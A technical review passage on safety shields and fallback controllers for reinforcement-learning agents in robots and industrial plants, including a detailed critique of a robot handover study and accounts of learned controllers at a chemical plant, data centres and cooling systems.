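One option is to permit contacts that can't injure anyone. In the simulated comparison, SARA shield completed 82.3% of the planned movement when it treated every contact as clamping and 92.6% when it classified contacts as clamping or free. The gain was the same for blunt and sharp tools, even though the team's limits for blunt surfaces are identical for both types of contact, so part of the improvement must have another cause.

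Classifying the type of contact helps light arms at a workbench more than heavy robots in a corridor. If a 100-kilogram delivery robot may hit someone's chest with no more than 1.6 joules of kinetic energy, it can move at only 0.18 m/s near people, whatever the type of contact.

#### Predicting people more narrowly

Another response is to assume less about what people might do. Parma and colleagues predict the gap between person and robot from the person's measured speed and acceleration. In the earlier example, this lets the robot come within 0.60 metres of a stationary person, instead of 1.48 metres. In simulations of 15,000 seconds with the same recorded person, a robot with a conventional speed limit completed 41 laps of its path, and one with their barrier function completed 994.

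That robot often swerved far off its path, however, so a second version slows down along the path and stays within a set distance of it. Its average error was 63% lower in simulation and about half as large on a real arm. If it finds no acceleration that satisfies every condition, it brakes as hard as it can.

The guarantee is weaker, however, because the prediction assumes that the person's acceleration stays constant while the robot stops. The 25-centimetre margin has to cover any error, but a resting hand that suddenly accelerates at 3 m/s² travels 45 centimetres in the 0.55 seconds the robot needs to stop.

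Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, replace the worst case with a statistical limit and the motion-capture system with two cameras. A neural network predicts where each joint of the body will be and how uncertain that prediction is. The team then compares predictions with what people really did in recordings set aside for the purpose. For each recording $i$, it calculates the score

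$$A_i = \frac{\text{actual error}}{\text{predicted uncertainty}}.$$

To cover a share $1-\epsilon$ of cases, the program takes a score $\alpha$ that at least that share of the recordings stayed below. It then draws a sphere around each predicted joint, with a radius of $\alpha$ times the predicted uncertainty. This technique, called conformal prediction, works even if the network's uncertainty estimate is wrong, as long as new situations resemble the recorded ones. If an image looks unfamiliar, the system uses its earlier prediction for a while, which cut interruptions by 24% in real use.

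The spheres had 7.6 times less volume than the worst-case ones, so they had about half the radius. If the same were true for people walking in the crowd example, 37% of the floor would be free instead of 11%.

The team also estimated, with 99.999% confidence, that dangerous failures occur no more than 0.95 times per million hours. That just meets the limit of one per million hours that collaborative robots commonly need, although certification has other requirements too. The estimate assumes that a person spends 2.3 minutes of each hour in the robot's workspace. For someone who works there all the time, the rate could be about 26 times higher if the risk grows with exposure. The system also handles only one person at a time.

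#### Relaxing the shield as it learns

A shield also has to be cautious about the robot itself, because engineers don't know exactly how well it brakes. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, let the shield start with cautious assumptions and relax them as measurements come in. Their main example is a train that must stop before a point $e$. Its real acceleration is $\theta u + \varphi$, where $u$ is the commanded acceleration and $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are unknown. The shield keeps a lower limit $\underline\theta$ and an upper limit $\bar\varphi$ on them. With position $x$, speed $v$ and a maximum braking command $B$, the train is safe as long as

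$$x + \frac{v^2}{2(\underline\theta B - \bar\varphi)} \le e.$$

Better measurements raise $\underline\theta$ and lower $\bar\varphi$, which shortens the guaranteed stopping distance. Engineers prove beforehand that the rule is safe for every value of these limits, so the program doesn't have to prove anything while the train is running.

Suppose the method is applied to a delivery robot moving at 1 m/s with $B = 2$ m/s², and measurements improve the shield's initial bounds from $\underline\theta = 0.6$ and $\bar\varphi = 0.2$ to 0.9 and 0.05. The guaranteed braking rate would rise from 1.0 to 1.75 m/s², shortening the robot's stopping distance by 21 centimetres. The robot would also stop 0.43 seconds sooner, so a person walking at 1.6 m/s would cover 69 centimetres less before it stops.

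In this example, $\theta$ and $\varphi$ never change, so old measurements remain valid. But real brakes wear, and a limit learned when they were new would become too optimistic. Engineers would have to discard old measurements after a set time and after each repair. Learning limits on people's speed this way would be even riskier, because engineers could observe a thousand calm visitors and still not know how fast another might run.

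#### Training with the shield on

An agent can also learn to avoid situations in which the shield has to act. In 2022, a robot arm learned to do this by going round the person, without any special instruction. This works only if there is a way round. In a dense crowd there may be none, and then neither training nor classification will keep the robot moving at a useful speed. The evidence so far supports shields for arms that work with one or two people. For robots in crowds, designers may have to accept very low speeds or keep the robot out at busy times.

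### What the agent learns from a replaced action

If an agent asks for 1 m/s and the shield allows only 0.4, the learning algorithm has to record one of these as the action that earned the reward. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four options:

- record the requested 1 m/s with the reward that followed
- do the same, but subtract a penalty because the shield had to act
- record the executed 0.4 m/s with its reward
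- record both the penalised request and the executed action

The first option is simple, but it teaches the agent that asking for 1 m/s near a person is harmless. The third accurately records what happened, which suits off-policy algorithms because they can learn from actions the current policy didn't choose. On-policy algorithms assume that the current policy chose every recorded action, so the first two options suit them better.

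The shield also changes which actions the agent tries. If an agent explores speeds evenly between 0 and 1 m/s and the shield projects everything above 0.4 m/s down to 0.4, then 60% of its attempts are at exactly 0.4 m/s, and it learns little about slower speeds. Random replacement spreads the attempts evenly over the safe actions, but it ignores what the agent has already learned. Masking preserves the agent's own pattern of exploration. However, the program must work out a large set of safe actions at every step, which is often too slow for a robot arm near a moving person.

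In tests with a simulated pendulum and a small drone, Krasowski and colleagues found that all three approaches were safe, that replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms, and that a penalty improved training. Penalties worked less well in the 2023 study by Thumm and colleagues. In a navigation task with moving obstacles, a penalty of 0.01 for each intervention had no effect, while a penalty of 0.1 made the agent put avoiding the shield first and neglect the task. As with other penalties, the right size depends on the task.

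An alternative is to check the whole action before it begins. The program adds a braking movement to the end of the action, bringing the robot to a complete stop, and tests whether the robot could touch a person along the way. If it could, one version tries random alternatives until one passes. The other draws a straight line to the intended end point and shortens the movement to the longest stretch that is free of contact. The ordinary shield still runs during the action, so a mistake in this check can cause an abrupt stop but not a collision.

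In a simulated task with an arm and a person, the ordinary shield intervened in up to 7.5% of steps at the start of training and 2.5% after training. Either version of the early check reduced this to about 0.25%, or roughly one intervention per 400-step attempt instead of ten. Random replacement did not reduce performance, and shortening reduced it slightly. In the navigation tasks, random replacement did worse because it often found no safe alternative. A Lagrangian method with a budget for interventions never produced a good policy on the arm task, even after extensive tuning.

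A robot is more comfortable to work beside when its shield intervenes less often, but designers should still keep the shield on after training. An agent trained behind a shield may never have experienced a collision, and if the algorithm recorded only the actions the agent requested, not the ones the robot carried out, the agent may have learned to rely on being stopped. Designers should also retrain the agent, or at least test it again, when they tighten the limits, for example because the gripper now holds a sharper tool.

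## Worked example of a robot taking a small object from a person's hand

The handover robot used as an example so far comes from ContactRL, a study that Mulkana and colleagues at the University of Glasgow published in December 2025. The paper gives enough numbers to check each step from the force limit to the trials with people, and checking them shows that the shield does not guarantee that the robot stays within the limit.

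### The 50-newton limit

The most secure way to offer something as small as a screw or a gemstone is on an upturned palm, but a gripper closing around the object may well touch the person's skin. Most earlier work on safe motion planning treated any contact as a failure. Mulkana and colleagues instead look for the fastest movement that ends with a contact force of at most 50 newtons.

That is stricter than ISO/TS 15066 requires for a hand. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists the specification's limits for sustained force as 140 newtons for the hand and fingers and 65 newtons for the face. The hand limit is doubled to 280 newtons for the first half-second of contact. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) used the same two hand limits in collision tests.

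The origin of the 50 newtons is less clear. Mulkana and colleagues cite two studies for it, but both cover different situations from an open palm in mid-air. Herbster, Behrens and Elkmann (2023), in *Modeling the Contact Force in Constrained Human-Robot Collisions*, modelled how hard a robot squeezes a trapped body part. *Modeling contact forces during human-robot interactions for performing activities of daily living* (2023) measured the force of tools used for brushing hair, wiping faces and shaving.

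A limit on total force also ignores the area of contact. Ten newtons spread over a square centimetre is a light press, but the same force through a screw tip of two square millimetres produces 50 times the pressure. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, point out that the permitted speed is proportional to contact area.

### What the agent observes and what it earns

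The agent observes nine numbers, none of which is a force. It can't sense contact and then push less hard, so it has to learn to make contact gently. Force appears only in the reward, which has four parts.

| Part | Value at each step | Final weight |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 500 on reaching the object, otherwise minus the distance to the hand | 1 |
| Safety | $50 - F$ on contact with force $F$, otherwise 0 | 2 |
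| Smoothness | Size of the change from the previous movement | 1 |
| Proximity | Length of the movement, scaled by the distance to the hand | 1 |

The paper prints the smoothness part with a plus sign, which would reward jerky motion. The text describes it as a penalty, so the plus sign is probably a misprint.

The safety part has a more interesting problem. The paper gives one formula for forces up to 50 newtons and another for forces above it, but both simplify to $50 - F$. Crossing the limit therefore brings no extra penalty. With the final weights, a step in which the gripper reaches the object and presses on the hand earns

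$$500 + 2\,(50 - F) = 600 - 2F.$$

A contact at 200 newtons still earns 200, far more than the agent would get for never reaching the hand. If the designers lowered the limit to 30 newtons, every contact would earn 40 less, and the agent's preference for gentle contacts over hard ones would stay the same. So the agent learns that gentler is better, but not that 50 newtons is a limit.

### Taking the reward apart

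To choose the weights, the team trained policies on five versions of the reward and tested them in 1,000 simulated handovers. With only the reaching part, the robot exceeded 50 newtons in 52% of runs. Adding the safety part with a weight of 1 cut this to 13% without adding time. Doubling that weight made the robot overcautious. Adding the smoothness part evened out its speed, but it still arrived too abruptly. The version with all four parts had a violation rate of 0.2% and a median peak force below 10 newtons, and it was the fastest of the safe versions.

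The drop from 52% to 13% is good evidence for putting force in the reward, because nothing else changed. The drop from 13% to 0.2% is harder to interpret, because the final version doubled the safety weight and added two parts. Those two parts are tiny. If positions are in metres, the proximity part adds less than one unit over a direct half-metre approach, while arriving one step later reduces the return by about six with a discount factor of 0.99. Some of the improvement may be luck in training.

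### Was the comparison fair?

Mulkana and colleagues also trained two constrained methods described earlier, constrained policy optimization and a Lagrangian method, on the same task. ContactRL instead adds a fixed penalty to soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that encourages varied actions.

| Simulated result | ContactRL | Constrained policy optimization | Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful handovers | 87.17% | 33.33% | 55.60% |
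| Average time | 0.50 s | 0.35 s | 1.08 s |
| Average force | 9.9 N | 6.1 N | 14.8 N |
| Number of violations | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Violation rate | 0.20% | 2.41% | 0.20% |

These figures don't quite agree. The evaluation used 1,000 episodes, so one violation would be 0.1% and seven would be 0.7%. The counts may come from one training run and the rates from all five, but the paper doesn't explain. The abstract also gives the success rate as 87.7%.

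ContactRL and the Lagrangian method tied on safety, but ContactRL completed far more handovers. The comparison of handovers looks uneven, however. The team tried five weightings for its own reward but reports no similar search for the other methods' settings. It also doesn't give their cost budgets or the amount of training each received. The paper says that all methods observed force, which contradicts its own list of nine observations. Overall, a well-tuned penalty seems to have done better than constrained methods that may not have been tuned at all.

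The comparison doesn't include a conventional controller. An engineer could program the arm to move quickly, then slow to five centimetres per second near the hand. Mulkana and colleagues argue that variable impedance control, which adjusts how stiffly an arm responds to contact, needs retuning for different people and objects. They may be right, but they didn't test this, so the study can't show that the task needed learning.

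### Does the energy cap guarantee 50 newtons?

The policy alone wasn't reliable enough for people. When the team let it choose its actions with some randomness in simulation, the arm jittered and sometimes lurched late in the approach. For the real arm they added a smoothing filter, which every four milliseconds blends about 53% of the previous command with 47% of the new one. After the filter comes a shield, in the form of a control barrier function that caps kinetic energy:

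$$\tfrac{1}{2} m v^2 \le 0.30 \text{ J}, \qquad m = 0.93 \text{ kg}, \qquad v_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.30}{0.93}} \approx 0.80 \text{ m/s}.$$

If the policy requests 1.2 m/s, the shield keeps the direction and scales the speed down by a third. Slower requests pass unchanged.

The cap limits the gripper's momentum but not how quickly the hand stops the gripper, so it doesn't guarantee that the contact force stays within 50 newtons. Mulkana and colleagues conclude that it does, because force depends on how fast momentum changes. At 0.80 m/s, a mass of 0.93 kilograms has about 0.75 newton-seconds of momentum. Stopping it in 15 milliseconds takes 50 newtons on average, and stopping it in 5 milliseconds takes 150.

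The stopping time depends on stiffness, and the table in Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi gives 75 newtons per millimetre for the hand. If the hand can't move, it absorbs all the energy, and the peak force is

$$F = \sqrt{2 \times 0.30 \times 75{,}000} \approx 212 \text{ N},$$

more than four times the limit. To stay within 50 newtons, the budget would have to be 0.017 joules, an eighteenth of the one used. For 0.30 joules to be enough, the hand would need a stiffness of about 4 newtons per millimetre. The softest region in the table, the abdomen, has 10.

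#### The missing arm

The paper's figure of 0.93 kilograms for the arm and gripper together is also doubtful, because Robotiq's *Specifications* (2019) lists the gripper alone at 925 grams. The arm weighs another 11.2 kilograms, according to *UR3e, UR5e, UR10e*. Only part of the arm's mass counts in a collision, and how much depends on its posture. The standard's rule of half the moving mass plus the load gives at most 6.5 kilograms. The table shows the peak force at 0.80 m/s for the gripper alone, for that maximum and for an illustrative value in between, taking the mass of a free hand as 0.6 kilograms.

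| Mass at the contact | Energy | Peak force, free hand | Peak force, immovable hand | Speed that keeps an immovable hand within 50 N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 kg | 0.30 J | 133 N | 212 N | 0.19 m/s |
| 3 kg | 0.97 J | 156 N | 381 N | 0.11 m/s |
| 6.5 kg | 2.1 J | 163 N | 561 N | 0.07 m/s |

Every force in the table is above 50 newtons. The force on a hand that is free to move would be within the standard's 280-newton limit for a brief impact, so the cap limits injury in that case. The force on an immovable hand exceeds 280 newtons once the effective mass is above about 1.6 kilograms.

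The calculation also leaves out the motors. Herbster and colleagues describe how, when a body part is trapped, the controller keeps pushing at the commanded speed until the robot detects too much force and brakes. At a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, a gripper pressing a hand against a table reaches 50 newtons in less than a millimetre of travel, however slowly it moves. An energy cap can't prevent that, so the robot must also react quickly to force.

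### The trials with people

Twelve healthy participants each held out five objects in two positions, three times, for a total of 360 handovers. The peak force was below 3 newtons in most handovers, below 7 in 95% and below 10 in all. The cylinder and the screw produced the highest typical forces and the cube the lowest. Forces were also higher when the hand was closer to the robot.

The statistics for these comparisons seem to cover only eight of the twelve participants. The degrees of freedom, which depend on sample size, are 28 for the objects and 7 for the positions, whereas twelve participants would give 44 and 11. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

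Mulkana and colleagues measured force with the sensor in the arm's wrist. Universal Robots (2025), the arm's maker, gives the sensor's range as 30 newtons and its accuracy as 3.5, so it couldn't have measured a contact at the study's limit of 50. Readings below 10 newtons are well within the sensor's range and should be reliable for steady pressure, but less so for brief knocks. By the spring model, the gripper alone would bounce off a free hand in about 7 milliseconds, and the team recorded a reading every 4, so the true peak could fall between two readings. The sensor also sits behind the gripper and doesn't register the part of the force that slows the gripper down. True peaks were probably somewhat higher than the recorded ones, but 10 newtons is far below the limit.

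The paper gives no success rate for these 360 handovers. In 30 separate reaching trials, only half of the movements ended within a centimetre of the target, and the average error along the z-axis, normally the vertical one, was 4.2 centimetres. Mulkana and colleagues attribute this partly to differences between simulation and reality and partly to the shield, which they say suppresses corrections near the target. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with the speed cap, which doesn't affect movements below 0.80 m/s, so the smoothing filter seems a likelier cause.

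### Why the forces stayed so low

The spring model can also be used to estimate speed from force. A peak of 10 newtons on a free hand implies that the gripper arrived at about 6 centimetres per second, or more slowly if part of the arm's mass is included. If the palm were as soft as an abdomen, the estimate would be 17 centimetres per second. Both speeds are far below the cap of 80, so the shield probably had no effect at the moment of contact. It may have acted earlier in the reach, since covering 30 centimetres in half a second requires an average of 60 centimetres per second, with a higher peak.

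The gentle contacts therefore came mainly from the policy's slow arrival, as they did in simulation, where the median peak was below 10 newtons without any shield. The participants also helped, since the team had told them to be cautious and some shifted their hands so that the gripper could pick up the object. Mulkana and colleagues say that this didn't affect the force measurements, yet they attribute differences between participants partly to how people positioned their hands. No trials left out the shield or had people keep their hands still, so it is unclear how much each factor contributed.

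This matters because the policy is the part without a guarantee. If an unfamiliar camera image led the policy to have the robot arrive at full speed, the shield would allow 0.80 m/s.

### What a workplace would still have to establish

#### Moving and resting hands

The simulated hand moved to a new position for each attempt, but the agent never observes the hand's velocity, and the cap limits only the robot's speed, not the hand's. If a hand rises at 0.5 m/s towards a gripper descending at 0.06 m/s, the formula gives about 93 newtons, even counting only the gripper's mass. A site would have to record how its workers move, add hand velocity to the agent's observations, and make the robot back away from a fast hand.

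The robot needs to move more slowly if the person's hand is resting on a bench. Moving at 0.1 m/s instead of 0.8 for the last five centimetres would add less than half a second and, if the effective mass is 3 kilograms, keep the impact within 50 newtons. The robot would also need to react quickly to force. Engineers would check the result by pressing the gripper onto a measuring device. They would have to convert the readings because, as the German accident insurers' institute IFA notes, the springs in such devices don't always match the stiffness of the body.

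#### Other tools and objects

A new gripper changes the mass, so someone has to recalculate the speed limit. A sharp object matters more because the standard's limits are too high to prevent an edge from damaging skin in a clamping contact, as Thumm and colleagues note. Since even a cube and a cylinder produced clearly different forces, each new shape needs its own trials, which should measure pressure as well as force. Site staff should also ask people whether the contact hurt, which Mulkana and colleagues leave to future work.

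#### Sensor faults

The shield keeps working if the camera fails because it doesn't use the camera, but the policy relies on it. If the image freezes while the hand moves, the gripper heads for where the palm was, which could now be the person's wrist. The robot should stop when the hand's tracked position is out of date or jumps. The published algorithm caps the commanded speed but only logs the arm's actual speed. A separate monitor has to check the actual speed, because a fault in the motor controller would otherwise go unnoticed.

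#### Other people nearby

The cap applies only to the gripper, and the study considers only one hand. The gripper could hit the face of a colleague who leans in to look, and at 0.80 m/s the formula gives about 190 newtons for the gripper's mass alone, compared with the limit of 65. For a different arm, the Franka Panda, Zanella and colleagues calculate a top speed of 0.10 m/s if the robot might trap someone's face. The robot's elbow can also hit a bystander, and neither the policy nor the shield accounts for this. Unless the site can keep everyone else out of reach, it needs either a shield that tracks whole bodies or a speed low enough for contact with a face everywhere the arm can go.

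## Putting a learned controller into a running plant

A distillation column or the cooling system of an occupied building has to keep running if the agent's policy fails, whereas a handover robot can stop and wait for an engineer. These systems usually already have a controller, which engineers can compare the agent with and fall back on. The hazards include an overfilled column or an overheated tank, rather than a gripper closing on someone's hand.

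### Setpoints, valves and interlocks

Most plants have two levels of control. At the lower level, a local controller holds one quantity at a target, called a setpoint, for example by running a compressor harder or more gently to keep chilled water at 7 °C. At the upper level, an operator or a program chooses the setpoints. Separate from both levels are interlocks, which are simple, fixed mechanisms that block a command or shut equipment down unless certain conditions hold.

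In supervisory control, the agent works only at the upper level, as at the Darmstadt heating plant. It can request the wrong water temperature but can't close a valve abruptly. Its decisions can still do harm. One building in the cooling experiments described below contained a clinic, and setpoints that were each permitted could together leave it too warm.

*A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes uses of reinforcement learning at both levels. It also describes cost budgets, which limit violations only on average, as insufficient for most engineering systems. Plants therefore need limits that hold for each command, especially when an agent moves valves directly, as one does at ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber.

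### From simulator to direct control at ENEOS

The agent runs a distillation column in Yokkaichi that separates butadiene, a raw material for rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Rain or snow could upset the balance, and conventional controllers had not worked. In Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura explained that the company chose this column because it did not want to replace controllers that already worked.

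According to Yokogawa (2022), the automation company that supplied the agent, engineers built a simulator of the column and trained the agent on it. They then ran the agent on live data and on past plant data, including periods when something had gone wrong, and asked experienced operators whether they agreed with its settings. If the agent's behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit unclear, the team went back to training. For the next six months, operators reviewed its suggestions and typed in the ones they accepted. The agent then controlled the valves itself for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022.

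The stages in the table follow the ENEOS project, with some additions from the other plants in this section and others that seem sensible.

| Stage | Who can stop the agent | Evidence needed for the next stage | Protection independent of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | The engineers | Stable control through simulated disturbances, and sensible settings on past and live data | The agent has no connection to the equipment |
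| Entry by hand | Any operator, by not entering a suggestion | Months of suggestions in varied conditions, with an explanation for each kind of rejected suggestion | The operator's judgement, alarms, interlocks and emergency shutdown |
| Direct control in a narrow range | Any operator at any time, and an automatic switch to the fallback controller | Limits kept in all seasons, and a measured gain over the old way of working | Fixed limits on each command, alarms, interlocks, emergency shutdown and the fallback controller |
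| Wider range | The same people and the same switch | New evidence for each extension | The same protections, which engineers check again for the new range |

An agent that suggests one adjustment every 15 minutes makes about 17,500 suggestions over six months of manual entry. Sakura said that the long review reduced risk and helped operators understand and trust the model. But operators enter only the settings they accept, so nobody sees what the rejected ones would have done. Under direct control the agent will carry those out too, so engineers should study the rejected suggestions most closely.

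Plants have carried out the last stage in different ways. ENEOS kept the agent on the same two valves and ran it for longer, through winter and summer temperatures about 40 degrees apart. Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia extended control from one part of the process to the next. Several coordinated agents run the plant's acid gas removal unit, which uses a liquid called amine to remove acid gases from natural gas. According to Yokogawa (2025), engineers trained the agents on a simulator, checked them, and connected them to the existing control system and its safety functions. They worked in three phases, until the agents controlled the core of the process. The announcement doesn't mention a period of manual entry or explain what happens to the other agents when an operator stops one of them.

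#### The telephone calls

In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the plant's project team says that operators telephoned one of its members several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the agent. The operators were nervous because the agent moved the valves in ways that had not occurred to them. The team says it had no worries at all, because the plant has safety instruments and staff could always stop the agent. Sakura says that nobody took over by hand during the 840 hours, so the agent apparently stayed on after every call.

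It is encouraging that the operators questioned what they saw, but less encouraging that they felt they needed permission to stop the agent. A trial that might become a world first gives everyone a reason to leave the agent running, and an operator who has to call for permission loses minutes. Before such a trial, plants should tell operators that they may stop the agent without asking, and should treat every stop as useful data.

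The team says the operators are now comfortable with the agent, but after more than four years of routine use, some may have little recent practice at running the column without it. The fallback is a person adjusting two valves by hand, since no conventional controller could run this column. Regular days of manual operation would keep operators in practice and give the plant a fair comparison for its energy savings.

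#### What a run without failures proves

If failures occur at random, 35 days without one are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure every 12 days. Sakura reports more than four years without a model-related problem, which lowers the highest compatible rate to about one every 16 months. That is a good record for a control program, but it is far from enough to show fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, a limit collaborative robots commonly have to meet. No plant could run a trial long enough to show that a learned model meets such a limit.

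The interlocks and emergency shutdown therefore have to work even if the agent does the worst thing it can. As Sakura put it, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". To be independent, these protections also need their own sensors. If the agent and the interlock share a level gauge and it sticks, the agent can overfill the column while the interlock receives a normal reading.

The evidence also applies only to the model that produced it. Yokogawa (2023) says the same model stayed in use after modifications to the plant during a maintenance shutdown. The company later reported that a new, more stable version went into use after the spring 2022 shutdown. These may be different shutdowns, but readers can't tell how much of the record comes from one model. ENEOS does at least keep its current model as a backup while it develops a new one.

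### Google's data centres in 2018

Google went through a similar sequence earlier. From 2016, a program recommended settings for cooling its data centres, and operators vetted and entered them. The operators found this took too much effort and asked whether they could have the savings without the manual work, according to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018). By August 2018 the system controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how combinations of actions would affect future energy use, and the system chose the best combination that met its safety constraints.

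Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards:

- The system discards actions when it has low confidence in its predictions.
- It checks each action against the operators' constraints, and the local control system checks it again on arrival.
- A monitor watches continuously for violations.
- A violation switches the system automatically to a neutral state.
- Transfers between controllers are gradual, to avoid sudden changes.
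- The cloud program and the data centre stay in constant communication.
- Conventional rules are ready to take over.
- People can override the system at any time.

The second check matters most if the cloud program has a fault, because the local system doesn't rely on the program's calculations. Google also deliberately limited the system to a narrow range of settings, accepting smaller savings, and planned to widen the range later. By Google's own measurements, cooling efficiency was initially 12% better than before the system took control, and about 30% better after nine months.

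People often cite this system as a success for reinforcement learning, but public sources don't establish that it used reinforcement learning. Gamble and Gao never use the term. A program that predicts the results of possible actions and picks the best could equally be predictive control, a method in which engineers use a model to plan ahead. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, declines to count the system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source that settles the matter. The best evidence for reinforcement learning is a later paper in which staff of DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane say that the core reinforcement learning algorithm in their experiments is similar to the one in the data centres. This makes it plausible that Google's controller also learned from the results of its own actions, but the comparison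 doesn't show how the earlier system worked.

### Cooling two buildings

That later paper, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), gives the full algorithm. The team tested it on two central cooling plants, one for a university campus and one for a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and the clinic. Each plant has several chillers, which cool water for the building, and cooling towers, which release the heat outside. The agent sets temperatures, flows and pressures, and decides how many machines run. Its reward is the negative of the energy used.

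The team and the building managers wrote down 59 constraints on the agent's actions and 24 on future sensor readings. An action constraint is easy to guarantee, because the program can check a setpoint before sending it. A limit on a future reading, such as a maximum water temperature, depends on the weather, the number of people in the building and the actions themselves. Every five minutes, the algorithm does the following:

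1. It generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy the action constraints.
2. For each combination, ten neural networks predict average energy use over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value each constrained reading will reach.
3. It discards every combination that might break a limit on a reading.
4. It usually picks the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, with a penalty if the networks disagree. In 5% of steps it explores instead, choosing at random with a preference for settings that look promising but uncertain.

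In step 3, a combination $a$ passes an upper limit $u$ only if

$$\mu(s,a) + \alpha\,\sigma(s,a) \le u,$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the ten predictions, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, and $\alpha$ is 1. Suppose the supply water must stay below 45 °F (about 7 °C). A combination with a predicted maximum of 44.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 passes. One with 44.6 and 0.6 fails, although its average prediction is within the limit.

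This filter is cautious, but it does not guarantee that the limits hold. If the real reading is normally distributed around the average prediction with standard deviation $\sigma$, a combination that only just passes has a 16% chance of breaking the limit. Searching thousands of combinations for the cheapest also tends to select ones that the networks have wrongly predicted to be cheap or safe. Luo and colleagues accept small violations. In the trial, the agent stayed within the limits most of the time, about as often as the conventional controller did.

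#### Learning without a simulator

Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator, so they skipped the first stage and began with logs from the conventional controller. That controller followed fixed rules and rarely varied its settings, so the networks learned to predict energy use well while ignoring the agent's actions. An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed this. The team therefore wrote tests based on engineering knowledge. For example, when demand is low, predicted energy use should fall if one of two running chillers switches off. These tests became the main basis for deciding whether to put a new model into service.

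The team eventually trained the networks only on data from the agent's own operation, even though the old logs were about ten times larger. Much of the useful experience therefore came from about 14 exploratory actions a day in occupied buildings. The filter applied to those actions too.

The networks retrained every day, which helped the agent adapt but also created a risk. In one case a chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the main supply sensor. The agent learned to compensate by setting the chiller to 47 °F, which kept the supply water at the 45 °F limit. If a technician then corrected the chiller's sensor, the same setting would give water at 47 °F until the networks had retrained on enough new data. Maintenance staff need to tell the people responsible for the agent when they recalibrate a sensor, and engineers should switch to the fallback controller until they have checked the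 networks' predictions.

#### Masks and rules for slow decisions

Luo and colleagues used an action mask to exclude settings that make no sense in the current weather. When it is cold enough outside, the plant can cool water without running the compressors, and the compressor settings then have no effect.

At the Darmstadt plant, a mask limits wear by removing options before the agent chooses. Once a gas engine starts, the agent can't choose "off" for that engine for three hours, or 60 of its three-minute steps. With both engines locked on, 36 of the 81 combinations remain. Such a mask must apply only to the agent, because the fallback controller and the interlocks have to be able to stop the engine at once if, for example, a tank overheats after one hour.

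The chillers must not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so turning one off requires a forecast of demand for the next two hours. The networks predict only 15 minutes ahead, and a mask can't extend that. Luo and colleagues gave this decision to hand-written rules and left the shorter-term decisions to the agent.

#### Giving control back

The fallback controller in the two buildings was the rule-based program that had run them before. It ran them by default, and the agent could act only after a building operator had switched it on. Control returned to the program automatically if the agent broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance or failed to produce an action. The agent's developers or Trane could also disable the agent if they were uncomfortable with what it was doing. In every case, a person had to switch the agent back on.

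In Darmstadt, conventional rules take over when the temperature in the middle of the buffer tank leaves its permitted range, and the agent resumes automatically once the temperature is back inside. Automatic resumption is convenient in a research trial, but at a working plant an agent with a bad policy could push the tank out of range many times a day, with the rules correcting it each time. Requiring a person to switch the agent back on ensures that someone notices each takeover.

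The constraints caused some of the handovers in the buildings. At times they contradicted each other, so no combination of settings could satisfy them all. The team found other mistakes by comparing the agent with the conventional controller, which sometimes took sensible actions that the constraints forbade the agent to take. Engineers can do part of this check before a trial by testing the constraints against old logs. If a trusted controller repeatedly broke a constraint, either the constraint is wrong or the controller should not be trusted.

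#### The 9% and 13% savings

The agent and the conventional controller ran the plants on alternate days for three months at each site. Luo and colleagues discarded data from the first two hours after each switch, then compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and demand. The agent used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Among other things, it learned to run the cooling towers harder, which saved more energy in the chillers than it added in the towers.

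The comparison was demanding in that engineers had tuned the conventional controller before the trial. But both trials took place between the warm and cold seasons, and the agent saved less when the weather was hot and demand was high. The saving over a whole year could therefore differ, particularly in a hot climate.

### The Darmstadt trial in full

Lademann and colleagues report a less successful deployment in more detail than most. They compared the agent with the plant's conventional rules over 90 simulated days, then ran each for three days on the real heating network. An arrow shows whether higher or lower is better.

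| Measure | Simulation, rules | Simulation, agent | Real plant, rules | Real plant, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (ct/kWh) ↓ | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Temperature shortfall (K) ↓ | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) ↑ | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Average engine run (h) ↑ | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ emissions (g/kWh) ↓ | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |
| Total reward ↑ | −1,839 | −1,345 | −95 | −297 |

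The 18% cost saving in simulation became a 4% loss on the real plant, where the agent was also less energy-efficient than the rules. Only its emissions were still slightly better.

The agent's learned behaviour is part of the explanation. It never used the second engine, and it used the heat store constantly, switching frequently between charging and discharging. This steadied the temperatures, but the agent didn't exploit price swings because it had no forecasts and gave too little weight to later savings. Its advantage in simulation therefore had to come from something else, and would carry over to the plant only if the real store and engines behaved like the simulated ones.

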